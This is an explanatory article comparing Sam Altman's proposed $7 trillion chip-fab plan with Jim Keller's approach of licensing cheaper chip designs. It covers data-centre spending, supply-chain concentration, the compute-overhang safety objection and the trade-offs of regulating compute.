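Tan's number can still be compared with Keller's argument. Nvidia's average price is about four times its direct cost. If Jalapeño cost as much to make as an Nvidia chip, did the same work and sold for half the price, the seller would still have a gross margin of about 50%, the level above which Keller expected competition. The margin could be higher if some of the saving comes from a better design. If accelerators make up 60% of a data centre's cost, as assumed earlier, halving their price would reduce a $7 trillion bill to $4.9 trillion.

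There is better evidence for the chip's energy efficiency. In August OpenAI published results from InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis ran with OpenAI's engineers in the lab. SemiAnalysis found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than any other chip it compared. OpenAI and Nvidia both support the benchmark, so the choice of test did not obviously favour either. Keller's second step needs energy efficiency most, but efficiency is different from cost per token because an efficient chip can be expensive.

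OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), and it still relied heavily on Nvidia for training. The chip has therefore had little time to affect what OpenAI pays for compute.

### What OpenAI has committed to spend

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX. The partners intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion. By autumn, OpenAI had also signed contracts for computing power, including a reported $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft.

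Altman put the total at about $1.4 trillion in late October 2025, for some 30 gigawatts of capacity. The following week he wrote on X that these were commitments over eight years, and that OpenAI expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue above $20 billion. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI had given investors a lower figure, about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The two sums cover different periods, averaging about $175 billion and $120 billion a year, so the plan had shrunk by less than the totals suggest.

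None of these sums is the amount OpenAI has paid. They also overlap, because the Oracle contract is part of Stargate and the $1.4 trillion includes both. Adding the three would count some data centres three times.

Altman's $1.4 trillion works out at about $47 billion per gigawatt, whereas the data centres in OpenAI's 2024 study would have cost $20 billion per gigawatt. Part of the increase is because his figure included years of operating costs. Nvidia's chips have also become more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning a B300 costs $2.26 an hour, compared with $1.17 for the older H100, so the B300 has to do almost twice as much work per hour before it saves its owner money.

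### What the industry has spent

Capital spending by the companies that own data centres is a better measure of money actually spent. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are the largest, and the table uses their reported results for 2024 and 2025. The last column shows the plans three of them announced in late January and early February 2026. Microsoft gave no figure for the calendar year, so its entry is an estimate based on its spending continuing at the late-2025 rate.

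| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $83 billion | $131 billion | about $200 billion |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion | about $150 billion |
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $115–135 billion |
| Total | about $250 billion | about $410 billion | $640–670 billion |

The three years add up to roughly $1.3 trillion, of which the companies had spent about $660 billion by the end of 2025. The total includes non-AI spending on Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but leaves out AI spending by Oracle, specialist AI cloud firms and every Chinese company. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October, so actual spending in 2026 may well exceed the plans.

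Adding Nvidia's revenue to the table would count much of the same money twice, once as the buyers' spending and once as Nvidia's sales. Adding OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would also double count, because Microsoft pays for the data centres first and OpenAI's payments cover that cost over the following years.

On these plans, the four companies' spending since the start of 2024 passed $1 trillion around the middle of 2026. This spending does not prove Keller wrong, because he was describing what compute could cost without the stacked margins, which these buyers paid. The sums at stake are now much larger. If Nvidia had made a gross margin of 50% in its latest quarter, its customers would have paid about $57 billion less for the same products, or about $230 billion less over a year at that rate.

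The $7 trillion figure looks less absurd than it did in 2024 if it means everyone's combined spending over many years. The four companies' total is a little under a fifth of that. If they kept spending at the planned 2026 rate, their total would reach $7 trillion in about 2035.

Spending $1.3 trillion would not necessarily buy what Altman wanted. At $20 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 28 to 65 gigawatts of data centres. By the rough division used earlier, the $7 trillion plan could have included 270 gigawatts. To provide as much compute from the smaller capacity, chips would have to do four to ten times as much work per watt as those Altman planned to buy.

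## Who would own and control the chips

Under Altman's plan, outside investors would have paid for new factories and existing chipmakers would have run them. This would have done little about Nvidia's dominance in chip design. Keller wants more companies to design their own chips, but his approach leaves the industry dependent on TSMC and a few memory makers. Both men want compute to be cheaper and more plentiful, which critics of Altman's plan argued in 2024 would make AI more dangerous.

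### Ownership under Altman's plan

The partners in Altman's plan, including OpenAI, would together have funded the new foundries, according to HITB's *Sam Altman seeking trillions for AI chip fabrication from UAE, others*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's Sam Altman seeking $7 trillion to solve the global chip shortage* adds that much of the money could have been debt and that none of it was for OpenAI. The mix of debt and shares would have affected who controlled the foundries, because a lender normally has no say in which chips a fab makes, while a large shareholder, as the UAE might have become, can help choose the people who decide.

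OpenAI's influence would have come mainly from its orders, because a customer that promises to buy much of a factory's output for years can often get its chips before other customers. TSMC, as the operator, would have kept its manufacturing know-how. Altman also approached Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix, and some of the 36 factories would have been in the Middle East, according to heise online's *Sam Altman wanted 36 new chip factories from TSMC and others*.

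The US government would have had no ownership stake, but it had something close to a veto because many AI technologies fall under its export controls. It opposed fabs in the Arab world, partly because it feared Chinese influence there, and Altman's plans changed to building in the United States first.

Altman argues for building so much compute because he expects it to become very valuable. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it would be "the currency of the future" and maybe the world's most precious commodity. He also expected "a giant power struggle" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans.

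Altman has since warned about concentrated power himself. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he said in an August 2026 interview that he feared both that humans would lose control of AI and that efforts to prevent this would leave power with a few companies, models or people. In November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

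Altman's chip plan could have helped competition if the fabs had sold to everyone at similar prices, because OpenAI's smaller rivals would have gained too. But if OpenAI had gotten chips first, the plan would have strengthened one of the companies that already had the most compute.

### Keller's alternative to Nvidia

When Morgan asked Keller in 2023 why anyone needed another AI accelerator, he answered that "the world abhors monopoly." In July 2024 he said on a podcast that Nvidia had the best processors but was "slowly becoming the IBM of the AI era" (Shibu, 2024, *Nvidia Is 'Slowly Becoming the IBM of the AI Era'*). IBM set the technical standard for personal computers in 1981, then lost most of the market to companies making compatible machines.

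Keller wants to weaken a monopoly by selling chip designs as well as chips. Tenstorrent offers customers a licence to use and change the code that describes a processor's circuits, or a finished chiplet (a small chip that a manufacturer combines with others in one package). The customer adds its own parts and pays a foundry to make the result. Keller told Morgan that such a customer can "own and control" its product. The customer also takes on the cost and risk of a chip project, and still has to pay Tenstorrent for the licence. Keller complained that Nvidia would not sell a customer a block of its design or customise one.

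Tenstorrent's processors use RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor can carry out). Anyone may build a RISC-V processor without paying to use those commands. Keller said he chose RISC-V after Arm, which licenses a rival instruction set, asked too high a price and did not want to modify its design. Companies can still charge for their own RISC-V designs, as Tenstorrent does for its high-end processor.

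Keller wanted to go further with open source, meaning designs and software that anyone can copy and change. In 2023 he planned to release Tenstorrent's AI software by the end of the year, and he hoped to publish a simplified AI processor once his engineers had removed its proprietary parts. He said he had seen twenty companies each put 50 people to work for two years on "exactly the same thing". That is 2,000 person-years, when one shared project the size of a single company's would have taken 100.

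Software is another reason customers stay with Nvidia. Developers have written much of the world's AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and usually have to adapt it before it will run on another company's chips. Many investors therefore call CUDA Nvidia's moat. In February 2024 Keller wrote on X that it was "a swamp, not a moat", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller criticizes Nvidia's CUDA, x86*. He objected that Nvidia had built it "by piling on one thing at a time". But messy software can hold customers as well as good software if it is hard to leave. Keller later suggested that a CUDA update might make it easier to move code to other chips, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Might End the 'CUDA Moat' With Its Latest Update*.

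Some buyers want the independence Keller offers. Hyundai invested in Tenstorrent when, by Keller's account, carmakers wanted alternatives to Nvidia and Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance chips. In June 2026 he told Ward-Foxton that governments building their own AI infrastructure and the leading AI labs both want control of their hardware and software. He had also pitched Tenstorrent's designs to Intel, Qualcomm and all the major data centre companies, one of which was considering its AI design for a small chip. Licensing may free these mostly very large organisations from Nvidia, but a university or a small start-up would still have to buy or rent chips.

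### Where the supply chain would stay concentrated

Nvidia had over 80% of the AI chip market in 2024, according to Shibu. Sloan (2024) reported in *Semiconductor giant TSMC is riding high after a 16% sales boost* that TSMC made about 92% of the world's advanced chips that year. A few cloud providers controlled most of the data centres outside China that could train large models, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

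| Layer | Leading companies | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | over 80% in 2024 |
| Advanced chip manufacturing | TSMC | about 92% in 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | nearly all of the supply |
| Most advanced chip-printing machines | ASML | the only supplier |
| Data centres able to train large models, outside China | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | most of them in 2024 |

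The 2024 shares may have shifted, because Google, Amazon and now OpenAI have their own accelerators. Nvidia's revenue has kept growing anyway.

Keller's approach would mainly change the first row. Suppose ten companies licensed designs and together took half of Nvidia's business. Nvidia's share would fall from 80% to 40%, but if TSMC made the chips for all ten, its share of manufacturing would stay the same. TSMC might even be able to charge more, with ten new customers bidding for its capacity. Similarly, after IBM lost control of the personal computer, dozens of companies competed to sell the machines, while Intel and Microsoft earned much of the profit by supplying the processor and the operating system.

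Tenstorrent has reduced its own dependence a little, since GlobalFoundries, a smaller rival of TSMC, made the chips Tenstorrent was selling in 2023. But it still depends on the big memory makers, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are the main suppliers of both HBM and the GDDR6 it uses instead. Samsung is also an investor in Tenstorrent.

Altman's plan was aimed at manufacturing. It would have relieved the shortage of capacity, but TSMC would have become even more dominant if it had run all 36 fabs. Samsung could have provided more competition by running some of them. Altman's and Keller's approaches could also work together, since new chip designers need somewhere to have their chips made.

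Each man's proposal suits his business. When Keller complains about Nvidia, he is also promoting his own products. He acknowledged this when he made the IBM comparison, adding, "I run an AI tech company so I have opinions about that too." For Altman, fabs built with other people's money would cut one of OpenAI's biggest costs. He gained another reason to want foundry capacity in October 2025, when he announced OpenAI's chip partnership with Broadcom, as Newsio's *OpenAI's hyperscaler ambitions are being put to the test* (2025) reported.

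### The compute overhang objection

A year before the Journal's report, Altman had argued that AI would be safer if there were less spare computing power around. In OpenAI's February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and for much more powerful systems to follow it slowly. One reason was that an early arrival would mean "less of a compute overhang" (quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong). A compute overhang is spare computing power that would let AI abilities jump quickly once someone finds a better method.

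If developers are already using nearly all the available chips when AGI arrives, they can't run it on a hundred times as many until fabs make more. That delay gives researchers time to find and fix problems. If the world instead waits twenty years to develop AGI while chips get cheaper, it could spread across a huge stock of hardware almost at once.

Altman's chip plan appeared to undercut this argument. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely objected that Altman now wanted to remove the chip bottleneck that was supposed to keep the takeoff slow. Scott Alexander made a similar point on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought Altman wanted one person to have the chip factories and power plants ready before the next big model needed them. Alexander expected that without the $7 trillion, companies would add capacity piece by piece over decades, with no monopoly.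 He preferred this because it left more time to prepare.

Some readers defended the plan in the comments on LessWrong's copy of Lovely's post, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*. One commenter, who worked on accelerators, argued that the danger comes from idle chips. If developers use each new chip immediately, they learn about failures as they go. The commenter contrasted this with a world that neglects AI while the cost of compute halves every two to three years. In that world, $7 trillion worth of compute would cost about $27 billion after twenty years, which many companies could afford.

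Another commenter replied that if a large stock of chips is the danger, making far more of them is a strange way to avoid it. Chips already in use are also part of a potential overhang, because a company can move them from serving customers to running or training a new system. The defenders' argument is strongest if the chips can run only today's kinds of model.

Lovely ended by inviting Altman to say whether he had changed his mind about overhangs. In March 2024 Altman repeated on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a short timeline and slow takeoff was "the safest quadrant". About five minutes earlier he had called for heavy investment in compute, without explaining how the two fitted together. His expectations have since moved towards a faster takeoff, which makes the objection more pressing but doesn't answer it. In early 2025 he called a fast takeoff "more plausible than I thought a couple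 of years ago", according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*.

Keller's February posts, as the press quoted them, were about cost and speed and did not mention safety, and he did not raise it in his interviews with Morgan and Ward-Foxton. One can infer from the overhang argument that much cheaper chips could create the same problem as many more fabs, though neither Lovely nor Alexander drew that inference about Keller. Hadshar and Lintz, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, named two possible causes of a sudden jump in compute supply: advances in computing technology and a sudden increase in capital. Keller proposed something like the first, and Altman's plan was an example of the second.

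If Keller cut the price of compute to a seventh, every AI company could buy seven times as much with the same budget. At the LessWrong commenter's rate of progress, prices would ordinarily take about six to eight years to fall that far. The price would probably fall gradually, because chips take years to design and foundries can't expand quickly, and that would make the risk much smaller.

### The regulatory trade-off

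Sastry and colleagues published their paper on 14 February 2024, three days before Keller's reply to Altman. Five of them worked at OpenAI. They argued that governments can regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects made by a few companies, and large data centres are hard to hide. One policy they considered was an international registry of AI chips. Manufacturers would give each chip an identifier, and sellers would report every transfer, so that regulators would know who had enough compute to train a powerful model.

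A registry is simplest when there are few companies to watch, but those companies and the governments that regulate them then have a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues listed this as a risk of regulating compute and warned that concentrated power can entrench inequality and suppress dissent. They proposed safeguards such as judicial review and exempting small-scale computing from regulation.

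According to the paper, regulating compute also works better when compute is expensive, because fewer people can then afford enough to build a dangerous system. As compute gets cheaper, AI development becomes "somewhat less governable". But the most capable models may keep needing more compute than almost anyone can afford, so regulators could still watch the leading developers while losing track of those a few years behind.

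Keller's approach would make chips harder to regulate by lowering their price and adding chip designers. The added designers would be a smaller problem as long as nearly all of them depend on TSMC, because a regulator could still count advanced chips where TSMC makes them and easily trace those of Keller's customers. That dependence also limits how much competition Keller can create. If many foundries could make competitive accelerators, buyers would benefit, but a registry would be harder to maintain.

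On 30 November 2026, Altman wrote on X that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Such a limit would apply to AI systems, not chip production. But a government trying to enforce it would probably need to know who had enough compute to break it, and that would be harder to find out if chips were cheap and plentiful, as Altman and Keller have both called for.
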